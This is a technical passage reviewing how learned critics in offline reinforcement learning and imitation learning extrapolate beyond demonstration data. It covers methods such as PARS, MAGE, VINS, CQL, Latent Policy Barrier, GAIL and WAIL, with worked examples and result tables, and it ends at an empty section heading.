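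The first change multiplies every reward by a large constant and uses layer normalisation in the critic. Normalisation fixes the length of the hidden vector, so the network has to distinguish inputs more finely to produce larger differences in score. Training on a recorded action then affects distant actions less. A new network's scores start near 0, so training raises the scores of recorded actions while those of distant actions stay low. The researchers reproduced this on a disc like Ball and colleagues', where multiplying the labels by 100 lowered predictions outside the disc relative to those inside.

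This argument depends on the rewards being positive. If each step before the goal earns a reward of −1, as in Luo and colleagues' convention, correct scores are negative. A distant action whose score stayed near 0 would then look better than anything the expert did.

The second change gives the critic artificial examples of impossible actions. Commands in these tasks have fixed limits, and the researchers sample actions at 100 to 200 times those limits, or at 1,000 to 2,000 times. They add a squared-error term to the critic's loss:

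loss = temporal-difference loss + α · average of (Q(s, a_impossible) − Q_min)²

Here Q_min is the lowest return the task allows, and α sets the weight of the penalty. The researchers chose the large gap deliberately. When they sampled impossible actions close to the limits, performance fell, probably because the penalty also distorted the scores of possible actions.

The critic's scores can also take many shapes within the gap. Suppose the expert's action of 0.5 has a score of 1 and the penalty pulls the score to 0 at −100 and at 100. The score must fall somewhere on each side, but it could keep rising until a = 50, far beyond the robot's limit of 1, because the penalty doesn't fix the peak at 0.5. Whether the score starts falling early enough depends on the network, so this has to be tested experimentally.

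The researchers tested PARS on 28 standard simulated datasets, with five random seeds each. The table gives average scores for PARS and for the strongest of the ten competing methods in each group.

| Tasks | Datasets | TD3+BC | Best competitor | PARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking through a maze | 8 | 20.5 | 60.6 | 81.6 |
| Manipulation with a simulated hand | 8 | 64.7 | 75.0 | 79.9 |
| Walking and running | 12 | 58.2 | 76.3 | 77.3 |

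Most of the gain comes from the mazes, where the data consist of many imperfect runs that the policy has to combine. On the four hand datasets recorded from experts, PARS finished within about three points of the best competitor, sometimes above and sometimes below. PARS uses four or ten critics at once and tunes about ten sets of parameters, so the table does not isolate the penalty's effect. In separate tests, though, the penalty added to the benefit of layer normalisation and reward scaling.

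The penalty made almost no difference to IQL. On three mazes, reward scaling raised IQL's scores by 15 to 23 points, and adding the penalty then changed them by two points or less. This is expected, because IQL's training never uses the critic's scores for unrecorded actions. The test doesn't show whether the penalty would help if the same critic were used to correct another policy's proposals.

### Drifting towards a constant

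In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained image and text networks on eight datasets and tested them on increasingly unfamiliar inputs, such as noisy photographs or sketches of familiar objects. The predictions moved towards a constant, which seems to contradict linear growth. This constant was usually close to the best prediction possible without using the input, which under squared error is the average training label.

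In their explanation, training inputs produce hidden features that line up with a few directions in the weight matrices, and each layer passes those directions on strongly. Unfamiliar inputs line up less well, so their features shrink from layer to layer. The output then depends mainly on the network's bias terms, which do not vary with the input. In the trained networks, these terms added up to roughly the best constant. Networks with layer normalisation behaved similarly.

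Kang and colleagues ran one experiment that comes close to testing a critic for continuous actions, though its actions were discrete. A network took a photograph as input and predicted the reward for naming each of ten classes and for abstaining. The reward was 1 for a correct name, −4 for a wrong one, and 0 for abstaining. The best constant prediction is therefore −3.5 for each name and 0 for abstaining. As the photographs became noisier, the predictions approached these values and the program abstained more often.

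That safe behaviour depended on having a separate output for each choice and on having failures in the training data. A robot critic usually takes the action as an input and outputs a single score. If that score reverts to a constant, all actions get the same score, so best-of-N selection becomes a random draw and the action gradient is close to zero.

The constant may also be too high. In ten successful mug recordings of 200 steps each, with γ = 0.99, the correct scores average 0.43. A critic that reverted to this average would score a mug lying on the floor as if it were about 83 steps from success.

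Linear growth and reversion to a constant can both occur because they involve inputs that differ from the data in different ways. Yue and colleagues consider inputs whose values become very large. A noisy photograph is unfamiliar even though its pixel values stay in the usual range. A robot critic that takes both camera images and commands could show either pattern, depending on which input has changed.

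Reversion to a constant also has an exception that matters for anyone using action gradients. Kang and colleagues altered images of handwritten digits by following a classifier's gradient in the direction that increased its error. The altered images were less familiar than the training images, yet the predictions moved further from the constant and the hidden features grew. Changing an action to raise a critic's score is similar, so a critic that reverts to a constant for random unfamiliar actions might still give very high scores to the actions its own gradient leads to.

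### Accurate values with the wrong slope

Even near the data, a critic can have accurate values and a misleading gradient. D'Oro and Jaśkowski bound the error in a policy's update direction using the error in the critic's action gradient, and their proof shows why the value error does not appear in the bound. For a policy that outputs one action per state, the true update multiplies the rate at which the action changes with the policy's parameters by the rate at which the value changes with the action, then averages this product over the states the policy visits. The estimated update differs only in taking the second rate from the learned critic. Its error therefore depends only on the difference between the true and learned action gradients, multiplied in each state by the first rate, which the constant L limits.

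Suppose the true value of an action is −(a − 0.5)², with its peak at 0.5, and the learned critic has a small ripple:

Q(a) = −(a − 0.5)² + 0.01 · sin(100a)

The learned value is never off by more than 0.01, but its slope can be off by as much as 1, because the slope of the ripple is cos(100a). At a = 0.2 the true slope is 0.6, so an error that large could reverse it. At exactly 0.2 the ripple adds 0.41, so the learned slope still has the right sign. At a = 0.22 the true slope is 0.56 and the ripple adds −1.00, so the learned slope is −0.44. Small gradient steps from either point end near 0.21, at a local maximum created by the ripple and far from the best action.

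The same critic ranks actions well. Its errors can change the difference between two scores by at most 0.02, so it correctly orders any two actions whose true values differ by more than that. Among the actions 0.2, 0.35 and 0.5, it picks 0.5. Its scores can also give a reliable slope over a wider interval. Between 0.12 and 0.32, they give a slope of 0.46 to 0.66, where the true average is 0.56. A Lipschitz constraint, which limits how steep a critic can be, would restrict the ripples but would not ensure that the remaining slope points the right way.

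Conversely, if a critic's scores are all off by the same amount, its slopes are still exact. *Robust Control with Gradient Uncertainty* (Qi, 2025) accordingly treats error in the value function's gradient as a separate source of uncertainty in control theory.

D'Oro and Jaśkowski checked critics' gradients on a simulated pendulum. They kept a randomly initialised policy fixed, trained only its critic, and computed the true action gradients by differentiating through the simulator. A critic trained with the ordinary temporal-difference loss failed to predict these gradients at all, while one trained with their own method, MAGE, predicted them steadily more accurately as training went on. They note that ordinary methods often learn reasonable policies despite such poor gradients. However, agents trained with those methods can keep collecting new experience as they learn.

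MAGE trains the critic by minimising

‖∇ₐ(temporal-difference error)‖ + λ · |temporal-difference error|

The first term makes the slope of the critic match the slope of its target, and the second keeps the values themselves accurate. Although the bound involves only gradients, the second term was necessary in D'Oro and Jaśkowski's pendulum experiment. When they removed it by setting λ to 0, the critic quickly became flat, with an action gradient near zero in every state, and the policy learned nothing useful. This happened even with the pendulum's true dynamics in place of a learned model.

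They do not know the root cause, but it may lie in the loss. If a critic gives every state and action the same score, its slope is zero at both the current state and the next one. The only error left in the first term is then the slope of the immediate reward. In the mug task, the reward is 0 until the mug hangs on the hook, so a constant critic would have no gradient error at almost every step. The value term rules this critic out, because no constant can equal both the reward of 1 at the last step and 0.99 times itself at the earlier steps.

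## Making values fall with distance from the demonstrations

Value Iteration with Negative Sampling (VINS), a method from Luo and colleagues, trains a critic to give states lower scores the farther they are from the demonstrations. An action that raises the score therefore tends to bring the robot back towards the demonstrations. Layer normalisation, penalties on impossible actions and gradient matching, by contrast, do not specify which way the critic should slope just outside the demonstrations. VINS learns from 100 or 200 successful runs, without letting the robot practise.

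### One expert, many value functions

Recordings cannot determine the expert's value at states the expert never visits. Suppose two people hang the mug along the same path, and someone then places the gripper two centimetres to the left of it. The first person steers back and finishes in 25 steps. The second knocks the mug over and reaches the 50-step limit. With a reward of −1 per step, that gripper position is worth −25 for one person and −50 for the other, yet their recordings are identical. Neither person would reach the position unaided, so more recordings would not reveal the difference.

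In a small grid world, Luo and colleagues show ordinary value learning extrapolating falsely to cells the expert never enters.

Because a critic of actions can also fit a consistent expert's runs while ignoring the action, VINS scores an action in two stages. A dynamics model M predicts the next state, and the critic V scores the prediction:

Q(s, a) = V(M(s, a))

In principle the model could ignore the action too. Luo and colleagues argue that it won't if each run has a different goal. The expert then takes different actions from the same state, and the model can't use the goal to tell them apart because it doesn't receive the goal as an input. Ten recordings that all end at the same hook would lack this variety.

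### The rule for unvisited states

Let U be the set of states the expert can reach, Vₑ the expert's value, and n(s) the state in U nearest to s. The critic should satisfy, up to a small error δ_V,

V(s) = Vₑ(s) if s is in U

V(s) = Vₑ(n(s)) − λ · ‖s − n(s)‖ if s is outside U

where λ sets how steeply the score falls. Luo and colleagues call this conservative extrapolation. They reason that if a state beside the path were better than its neighbour on the path, the expert would probably have gone through it. This isn't always true. Some unvisited gripper position may be closer to the hook, and the expert may have missed it only because no run started nearby. But the rule can misjudge the true value and still be useful, as long as it ranks the possible next states in an order that leads the robot back.

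For that, λ has to outweigh progress towards the goal. Suppose the gripper is 2 cm off the path and the nearest demonstrated state is 20 steps from success. One action moves the gripper forward, parallel to the path. Another moves it half a centimetre closer to the path but makes no progress. The next states score:

- forward: −19 − 2λ
- back towards the path: −20 − 1.5λ

With λ = 1 per centimetre, moving forward has a value of −21 and moving back has a value of −21.5. With λ = 10, the values are −39 for moving forward and −35 for moving back. The correction, moving back, has the higher value whenever λ is above 2.

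The critic does not choose freely among all actions. A policy π_BC, cloned from the same demonstrations, proposes an action, and VINS looks for a better one nearby:

π(s) = the action a that maximises V(M(s, a)), subject to ‖a − π_BC(s)‖ ≤ ζ

### Training the critic and choosing an action

Training repeats three updates, and the fourth step below runs only when the robot acts:

1. Draw recorded steps (s, a, r, s′) and train V with the temporal-difference loss (r + V̄(s′) − V(s))², where V̄ is a slowly updated copy of V.
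2. Add Gaussian noise to each recorded state s to make a negative example s̃. Train V on it with the loss μ · (V̄(s) − λ‖s − s̃‖ − V(s̃))², where μ is a weight.
3. Train M to predict each recorded next state.
4. To act, draw random offsets around the cloned action, predict where each resulting action leads, and execute the one whose predicted state scores highest.

The second update treats s as the demonstrated state nearest to s̃. Luo and colleagues justify this by picturing the demonstrations as a thin surface in a high-dimensional space, where a random direction is almost perpendicular to the surface. The approximation is worse in a low-dimensional space, where noise may push a state forward along the path and the loss then gives a good state too low a target.

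The fourth step only ranks actions. Luo and colleagues call gradient ascent the natural choice, but they found random search sufficient because their actions have few dimensions. The randomness also seemed to reduce overfitting slightly. They report no success rates for gradient ascent, so their experiments test the critic's ranking of nearby actions but not its action gradient. By the chain rule, that gradient is the slope of V times the rate at which the predicted next state changes with the action. Even if the slope of V points straight back to the path, the action gradient can be wrong if M mispredicts how the next state changes with the action.

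### Why the policy stays near the demonstrations

Luo and colleagues prove that a policy of this kind stays close to U under four assumptions:

- On U, the cloned action is within δ_π of the expert's.
- Within a distance ε of U, and for actions within ζ of the cloned one, the model's predictions are within δ_M of the truth.
- The dynamics allow small errors to be corrected. If the robot is at a distance d ≤ ε from a demonstrated state, some action within L_c · d of the expert's action there leads to a state at most c · d from U, for a fixed c below 1.
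- The cloned policy, the value functions, the true dynamics and the map n(s) all change at limited rates as their inputs change. The constants L_π, L_V, L_M and L_n denote these limits.

The third assumption matters most. It excludes situations the robot can't recover from, such as having fallen off a cliff. In the mug task, it may well hold when the gripper is two centimetres off course, but it fails once the mug has shattered.

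The theorem also requires a wide enough search and a steep enough penalty:

ζ ≥ L_c ε + δ_π + L_π ε

λ ≥ K / ((1 − c) ε), with K = 2 L_V L_n L_M ζ + 2δ_V + 2 L_V δ_M

(The printed theorem omits the last ε in the first condition, but the proof includes it.) A robot that starts in U then stays within ε of U at every step. If the expert's value also rises by at least ρ per step, and the errors are small compared with ρ, the robot comes close to the goal within 2|Vₑ(s₀)|/ρ steps. With a reward of −1 per step, ρ is 1, so the policy needs at most about twice as many steps as the expert.

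The proof considers one step at a time. If the robot is within ε of U, some correcting action would bring it within cε, and the first condition puts that action inside the search range, so the action VINS chooses must score at least as well. An action that leads further from U can match the correction only if its nearest demonstrated state is more valuable or the networks' errors raise its score. All the candidates are close together, so these advantages add up to at most K, which limits the extra distance to K/λ. The new distance is therefore at most cε + K/λ, which the second condition keeps within ε. With c = 0.5, ε = 2 cm and K = 3, a penalty of λ = 3 per centimetre gives a bound of 1 + 1 = 2 cm.

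A steeper penalty can't compensate for a poor dynamics model, because it also magnifies the model's errors. The model can make the correction look δ_M further from U than it is and a bad action look δ_M closer. In this example, the model's error has to stay below half a centimetre, whatever λ is.

The theorem takes all these errors as given and doesn't establish how many demonstrations would make them small. U contains every state the expert could reach, and ten recordings sample those states only sparsely. The critic, the model and the cloned policy all have to generalise to the states between the recordings.

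### Success rates with and without negative examples

Luo and colleagues tested VINS on three simulated tasks for a seven-jointed arm: reaching a point, picking up a block and placing it at a target, and pushing a block to a target. The demonstrations were successful runs of a policy trained to convergence with reinforcement learning. They estimated each success rate from 2,000 trials and averaged over ten random seeds for picking and pushing.

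The only test with ten demonstrations was reaching, where VINS succeeded in 99.3% of trials and cloning in 98.6%. This task is too easy to show much about the critic. The table gives success rates in percent for the harder tasks, including versions of VINS with one part changed.

| Method | Pick, 100 runs | Pick, 200 runs | Push, 100 runs | Push, 200 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 66.8 | 82.0 | 37.3 | 51.3 |
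| VINS | 75.7 | 84.0 | 44.0 | 55.2 |
| VINS without negative examples | 48.5 | 71.6 | 29.3 | 38.7 |
| VINS without the search around cloned actions | 28.5 | 43.6 | 14.3 | 24.9 |
| VINS with the true dynamics | 76.3 | 87.0 | 48.7 | 63.8 |
| VINS with the true dynamics, without the search around cloned actions | 51.4 | 62.3 | 40.7 | 42.9 |

The critic improved on cloning in all four settings, and by more with 100 demonstrations than with 200. Without negative examples, it made the cloned policy worse in every setting, by 8 to 18 points. An ordinary value function learned from demonstrations was thus harmful even for choosing among small changes to an action. The negative examples made the critic helpful, although they add no new observations of the task, only an assumption about where scores should decrease.

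Performance fell even more when VINS searched the whole range of actions, centred on zero, instead of searching around the cloned action. Luo and colleagues suspect that the dynamics model caused this, because it had learned only from the demonstrations and was probably inaccurate for other actions. But even with the true dynamics, searching the whole range did worse than plain cloning in three of the four settings. The critic must therefore also be unreliable further from the data, unless the random search was too coarse to find good actions.

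Several choices made the VINS critic's task easier. The researchers selected its inputs by hand, using the positions of the arm and the block for pushing and adding the gripper for picking. They perturbed only the arm or the gripper, with noise scaled to how much each measurement varied in the demonstrations. They also created extra training states by interpolating between consecutive recorded ones. The cloned policy kept the full set of measurements because it performed worse without them. The critic also used layer normalisation, and the experiments do not separate its effect from that of the negative examples.

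### Penalising unseen actions

Luo and colleagues argue that a critic should penalise unseen states but not unseen actions. If the gripper drifts left, the robot needs a command to move right, which the expert may never have given because the expert never drifted. A critic that penalises every unfamiliar action would penalise this correction.

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) does penalise unseen actions. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the temporal-difference loss. In its most common form, the loss is the average over recorded steps of

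α · [ log Σₐ′ exp Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a) ] + ½ · (Q(s, a) − target)²

where a is the recorded action and the sum runs over all possible actions a′. The logarithm of the sum is a smooth version of the maximum, so the penalty mostly lowers whichever actions score highest. The term −Q(s, a) raises the recorded action in return. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial, explains that the ordinary loss anchors the recorded actions, so the penalty should mainly lower unrecorded ones.

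In the earlier mug example, the recorded action had a score of 1 and an unrecorded action b had a false score of 3. If these were the only two actions, the penalty would push b's score down with a strength of α · e³/(e³ + e¹), or 0.88α. Once b's score was 3 below the recorded action's, the push would be only 0.05α. The push never reaches zero, and no other term counteracts it. With a sufficiently flexible network, this gives the critic a peak at the recorded action, which ordinary value learning lacks on expert data.

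Kumar and colleagues designed the penalty to prevent overestimation. They prove that, with a large enough α, the average score under the learned policy is no higher than the policy's true value. They also prove that the penalty widens the score gap between recorded and unrecorded actions. To simplify the derivation, they assume that every action has nonzero probability in the data at every recorded state. Ten demonstrations with one action per state violate this assumption.

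The limited human demonstrations that Kumar and colleagues used for a simulated hand are a closer match. The better of the two versions of CQL they tested beat cloning on all four tasks: 55.8 against 34.4 for spinning a pen, 4.4 against 1.5 for hammering, 9.9 against 0.5 for opening a door, and 0.35 against 0.0 for moving a ball. An expert scores about 100 on this scale, so only the pen result shows a useful level of skill.

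CQL applies its penalty only at recorded states, so Luo and colleagues' objection concerns how the critic generalises from them. Two centimetres to the left of the expert's path, a smooth critic will probably still give its highest value to a command near the one the expert gave on the path. Following the critic's gradient would then move the gripper parallel to the path instead of back to it. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that training never queries the critic at unseen states, although the policy may reach them when it runs.

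VINS, too, restricts unseen actions, by forbidding any action further than ζ from the cloned one. Removing that limit cut its success on picking from 75.7% to 28.5%. VINS also needs its dynamics model to predict the effects of unseen actions accurately, which moves part of the extrapolation problem from the critic to the model. The case for tolerating unseen actions therefore applies only where the robot can predict their consequences.

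### Tests of penalties on states

The advantage is clear when the consequences of each action are known exactly. In *State-Constrained Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hepburn, Jin and Montana (2024) compared two rules in a 10-by-10 grid maze with only four recorded runs. One rule allowed only recorded actions, and the other allowed any move to a neighbouring recorded state. The first led to the goal from 11 of the 57 recorded states, no better than cloning, while the second led there from all 57. They also prove that in deterministic problems the second rule never gives a worse policy than the first.

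A robot has to estimate which states it can reach, so Hepburn and colleagues trained one model to propose an action between two states and another to check where that action leads. On nine large walking and running datasets, their method scored a total of 813 points and IQL scored 693. On six maze datasets for a four-legged robot, their method scored 310 and IQL scored 378. The methods also train the policy differently, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of the choice of constraint.

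Li, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Dealing with the Unknown*, made a more controlled comparison, testing CQL with and without a penalty on unseen states. They trained several dynamics models and treated a state as unfamiliar when the models' predictions of the next state differed. The penalty lowers scores at unfamiliar states and raises them at recorded ones. In one test, the data were about 1,000 expert runs through a maze, all from the same start to the same goal, and the learned policy then had to start from random positions. CQL with the penalty did better than plain CQL on both mazes they tried.

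The method beat CQL on three of four simulated walkers with standard expert datasets, but beat cloning on only two. Li and colleagues attribute the shortfall against cloning to scores that are too low at unfamiliar states and actions. The penalty appears to help with human demonstrations of pen spinning, raising CQL's score from 54.5 to 63.1.

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative State Value Estimation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, choose which states to penalise by using a dynamics model instead of random noise. The model predicts where the current policy would go one step after each recorded state, and they lower the critic's scores there. They describe the result as a soft "river" of low values around the dataset. The penalty falls where the policy is likely to go, whereas VINS perturbs states in every direction. But their loss has no distance term, so unlike the rule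 in VINS, it does not specify how the score should change further from the data. Their guarantee also covers only the average value over a distribution of states, so individual states can still be overrated.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) perturbs recorded states with Gaussian noise, as VINS does, but uses the perturbed states to train the policy. From each perturbed state, the policy learns to choose an action that a dynamics model predicts will lead to the next recorded state. Training gives more weight to next states with higher values than the current one, so the policy is more likely to return to good parts of the dataset than to poor ones.

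They prove that without noise, the best policy under this training term uses only actions in the data. This removes much of the conflict between the two kinds of penalty. Aiming for the recorded next state favours the recorded action on the path, but can favour an unrecorded action off it. On a mixed-quality dataset from a running robot, Mao and colleagues found that their policy stayed almost entirely within the recorded states. CQL's policy tended to reach unseen states with extremely low true values, even though its training penalises unseen actions.

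A critic can also be designed so that its scores fall with distance from the data. *Learning Value Functions from Undirected State-only Experience* (2022) defines the value as 1 − ‖φ(s)‖, where φ(s) is a vector of learned features. The method relies on unfamiliar states producing random features, whose length lowers the score. However, Kang and colleagues found that features often shrink on unfamiliar inputs. If φ(s) did the same, the score would rise towards its maximum of 1.

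### Distances between camera images

Luo and colleagues concede that Gaussian perturbation may make no sense for camera images. Random noise on the pixels produces a speckled photograph of the same scene, but when a gripper moves two centimetres, many pixels change together and the photograph stays clean. The pixel difference between two images is therefore a poor measure of how far the robot has drifted. Luo and colleagues suggest making the negative examples in a learned representation instead.

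Sun and Song (2025), in *Latent Policy Barrier*, adopt the idea of measuring distance in a learned representation but do without artificial negative examples. They take the image encoder of a cloned diffusion policy, which turns each image into a vector z, and score a state by its squared distance to the nearest demonstrated one:

δ(z) = ‖z − z_nearest‖²

This resembles VINS's rule without the expert's value. A dynamics model predicts the vector a candidate action will lead to. When the current distance exceeds a threshold, the gradient of the predicted distance steers the last 10 of the policy's 100 denoising steps.

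The policy learned from about 40 demonstrations per task, or 50 per task in a suite of ten tasks. The dynamics model also learned from 150 to 270 additional runs by partly trained versions of the policy, so the corrections relied on more than expert data. The table gives success rates in percent. Filtered cloning retrains the policy on the demonstrations and the successful additional runs.

| Task | Cloning | Filtered cloning | CQL | Latent Policy Barrier |
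|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit a square nut on a rod | 56 | 65 | 0 | 65 |
| Two-arm transport | 68 | 79 | 0 | 85 |
| Assemble a frame and hang a tool | 27 | 29 | 0 | 39 |
| Push a T-shaped block | 51 | 59 | 29 | 65 |
| Suite of ten household tasks | 65 | 71 | 0 | 75 |

Sun and Song suggest that CQL failed because it lacked a dense reward. CQL had some success only on the block-pushing task, which was also the only task where it received a reward for partial progress.

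Their other tests compare ways of using the same score. On the transport task, guidance during denoising reached 85%, a sampling-based search 80%, and ordinary gradient descent on the action 73%. On the tool task the figures were 39%, 32% and 26%, with uncorrected cloning at 27%. The gradient helped most when the diffusion policy continued to shape the action. Sun and Song explain that unrestricted descent can produce actions unlike those the policy and the dynamics model were trained on.

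The representation mattered just as much. Success on the nut task fell to 47% with an encoder trained only to reconstruct images, below the uncorrected policy's 56%. It was 61% with a general-purpose image encoder and 65% with the cloned policy's own encoder. Cloning trains the encoder to keep what is useful for choosing actions, so distances in its representation are probably less sensitive to irrelevant parts of the image.

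Sun and Song also adapted CCIL, a method that generates artificial corrective examples near the demonstrations, to work on the encoder's vectors. These examples train the policy, not a critic. They raised success on the nut task from 56% to 63% but lowered it on the tool task from 27% to 14%. Replacing the policy's own runs with noisy copies of the demonstrations when training the dynamics model lowered success from 85% to 73% on transport and from 39% to 30% on the tool task.

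A rule based only on distance from the demonstrations does not reward progress on the task. When Sun and Song set the threshold too low, so that corrections came too often, the robot could get stuck while inserting the hook into its base. VINS's rule includes the value of the nearest demonstrated state, so it favours moving forward among states equally far from the data. Setting Sun and Song's threshold also takes more data. *Learning Robust Visuomotor Policies via Dynamics Alignment* (2025), which reimplements their method for comparison, estimates the threshold from additional runs of the trained policy.

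## Training the critic to tell the expert from the policy

VINS makes its negative examples by adding noise to demonstrated states. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016, takes them from the policy's own behaviour. A classifier called the discriminator learns to tell the policy's states and actions from the expert's, and its output becomes the policy's reward. This critic therefore trains on the kind of proposals it has to score. But the robot has to practise throughout training, so ten recordings alone are not enough.

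### The discriminator as a critic

Xiao, Ziesche and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning*, describe the procedure. With D(s, a) as the estimated probability that a state and action came from the expert (some papers use the opposite convention), each round has three steps:

1. The policy acts, and software records the states and actions.
2. The discriminator trains on these and on the expert's recordings. Its loss is the average of −log D(s, a) over expert samples plus the average of −log(1 − D(s, a)) over policy samples.
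3. A reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy to raise the total of a reward such as −log(1 − D(s, a)).

If the expert produces a state and action with density p_E and the policy with density p_π, the loss is lowest at D = p_E/(p_E + p_π). Rearranged:

log D − log(1 − D) = log(p_E/p_π)

The left side is the discriminator's logit, which is positive for state-action pairs that the expert visits more often than the policy does. Replacing Q with this logit in the tilted distribution, with β = 1, gives exactly the expert's policy. This is because the tilt multiplies the policy's probabilities by p_E/p_π, and Z(s) absorbs the factors that depend only on the state.

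This correction fits only the policy that supplied the negative examples. Suppose that in some state the expert grips the mug's handle 80% of the time and its rim 20% of the time, while the policy does the reverse. The ratios are then 4 for the handle and 0.25 for the rim, and they correct the policy perfectly. The same ratios would push a second policy that already matches the expert from 80% handle grips to 98%. In a state the expert never visits, p_E is zero for every action, so even an ideal discriminator gives them all the same score.

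The signal also disappears once the policy matches the expert, because the best discriminator then outputs 0.5 everywhere and the reward is constant. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the discriminator from a converged GAIL run is not a valid reward function. That discriminator would be equally useless for ranking another policy's proposals.

### Two points a distance apart

A discriminator can also stop informing the policy at the start of training, when the policy is still far from the expert. Its lowest possible loss is 2 log 2 − 2·JS, where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the expert's distribution P and the policy's distribution Q:

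JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

P is the expert's distribution, Q is the policy's, and M is an equal mixture of the two. Suppose the expert's samples all lie at 0 and the policy's all lie at a distance d. If d is above 0, M gives each point a probability of ½, so KL(P ‖ M) and KL(Q ‖ M) both equal log(1/½) = log 2. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average of these, so it is also log 2, about 0.69. It drops to 0 only when d is 0, so it stays the same when the policy moves from 2 cm away to 1 cm away.

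The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. Here all the mass moves from one point to the other, so the Wasserstein distance is d, which halves when the policy's error halves.

A real discriminator is a smooth function and may still slope between the two points, but further training can remove that slope. With d = 2 and a discriminator whose logit is k(1 − x), the loss keeps falling as k grows. At the policy's position, the reward −log(1 − D) rises towards the expert at a rate of kD, which is 0.27 for k = 1 and 0.00045 for k = 10. The discriminator with k = 10 is the better classifier, but it gives nearly the same reward to every action the policy tries, so reinforcement learning gets little signal about which actions to favour.

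The logit's slope, by contrast, is k, which grows with training, so whether the signal vanishes depends partly on how the reward is computed from D. But in many dimensions, even a steep logit's gradient may not point in a useful direction, because any boundary that separates the two sets of samples gives a low loss.

### A critic with a limited slope

The Wasserstein distance can also be written as a critic's training objective. The critic f should maximise

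average of f over expert samples − average of f over policy samples

subject to |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ ‖x − y‖ for every pair of points. This Lipschitz constraint limits the critic's slope to 1. In the two-point example, f(x) = −x reaches the maximum of d, and its slope leads towards the expert from everywhere in between.

In the earlier example of two linear critics, the expert always took the action 0.5, which left the slope undetermined. If the policy proposes 0.3 and 0.8, the best Wasserstein critic between those actions is −|a − 0.5|, up to a constant. This critic has the peak at the expert's action that the linear critics lacked. But if the policy proposes only 0.8, the objective fixes the slope only between 0.5 and 0.8. The score could keep rising as the action falls below 0.5, and the critic's gradient would then move a different policy that proposed 0.3 further from the expert's action.

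Neural networks do not satisfy the constraint automatically. Tang, Hiraoka and colleagues (2023), in *HumanMimic*, give the usual remedy, a gradient penalty:

loss = average of f over policy samples − average of f over expert samples + λ · average of (‖∇f(x̂)‖ − 1)²

Each x̂ is a random point on the line between an expert sample and a policy sample. The penalty pulls the size of the slope towards 1 at these points, and the first two terms determine its direction. Layer normalisation limits the score but leaves the slope largely unconstrained within the robot's range.

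Xiao and colleagues use another penalty in their method, Wasserstein adversarial imitation learning (WAIL). For each pair of an expert sample y and a policy sample x, they subtract from the objective

(1/4ε) · max(0, f(y) − f(x) − ‖y − x‖)²

so the expert's score can exceed the policy's by little more than the distance between them. As in VINS, the measure of distance matters. WAIL uses the Euclidean distance between combined state and action vectors, which need not reflect how hard it is to get from one to the other.

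### Reward surfaces with few demonstrations

Xiao and colleagues compared WAIL with GAIL and behaviour cloning on nine simulated control tasks. The demonstrations came from policies trained by reinforcement learning, and each contained about 50 state-action pairs. WAIL needed only one demonstration per task to approach the expert's performance on all nine. GAIL needed more than 80 demonstrations to reach that level on Reacher, a two-joint arm. The learning policies in these experiments could practise as much as the experts had during training.

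They also mapped the two critics on a simulated humanoid, whose states and actions together have 393 dimensions. They projected the expert's data onto a plane, where the points formed two wings. They then converted each point of a grid on the plane back into a state and action and scored it with each critic.

With one demonstration, WAIL gave high scores mainly to one of the two wings, but with 80 or more, its scores formed a smooth surface that rose along both. GAIL's discriminator saturated when it had few demonstrations, and the policy failed to imitate the expert. With 25 demonstrations, the discriminator separated the expert from everything else but gave almost the whole plane the same score.

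The maps support the claim that a Wasserstein critic keeps a slope where a discriminator goes flat, but they are weaker evidence that the slope is correct. Many points on the plane are states and actions far from the expert's data, and Xiao and colleagues did not check the critic's scores there against true returns. A flat GAIL surface after training is also ambiguous, because a discriminator goes flat when it can no longer distinguish the policy from the expert.

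### Unbounded scores and the sign of the reward

The Lipschitz constraint limits how fast the score changes, but the score can still become very low far from the expert. Tang and colleagues met this problem when they trained a simulated humanoid to walk and run from about 43 seconds of reference motion. They rewarded natural movement with e^f, where f is the Wasserstein critic's score. Early in training, the scores of the policy's movements quickly became strongly negative. At f = −10 the reward is only 0.00005, so the policy failed to learn natural motion, which is the same problem the Wasserstein critic was meant to prevent.

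To solve this, they replace f in the first two terms of the loss with tanh(ηf), which stays between −1 and 1. They recommend an η between 0.1 and 0.5. With η = 0.3, lowering a score from −10 to −20 changes the tanh by only 0.005, so these terms do little to push the score down further. They also weaken the gradient penalty so that it applies only to slopes above 1.

An ordinary discriminator can also work well with few demonstrations if training limits its slope. Wang (2021), in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, trained GAIL with a gradient penalty on five expert runs per task and compared eight ways of turning D into a reward. The table gives normalised returns for four of them, where 1 is the expert's return.

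| Reward | Ant | BipedalWalker | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Reacher | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.10 | 1.01 | 0.91 | 1.07 |
| D | 1.11 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.01 | 0.92 | 1.08 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 0.01 | 0.32 | 1.11 | 0.00 | 0.91 | 0.00 |
| log D | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.10 | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.00 |

With the reward in the first row, the policy performs close to the expert on all six tasks. Wang shows the comparison between the ordinary and Wasserstein versions only for BipedalWalker, where they did similarly well with the rewards in the first two rows. All versions used the gradient penalty, so the penalty may account for much of the benefit that other studies attribute to the Wasserstein distance.

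All four rewards increase with D, so for any fixed discriminator they would rank candidate actions identically, and their action gradients would point the same way. Yet policies trained on them ranged from complete success to complete failure, because training maximizes the sum of the rewards over a run. Since log D is never positive, each extra step can only lower the total, and the policy scores higher by ending the run early, for example by falling over. log D worked on HalfCheetah and Reacher, the two tasks in which a run cannot end early. A critic that fails as a training reward may therefore still rank proposals well.

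### Towards the expert or towards success

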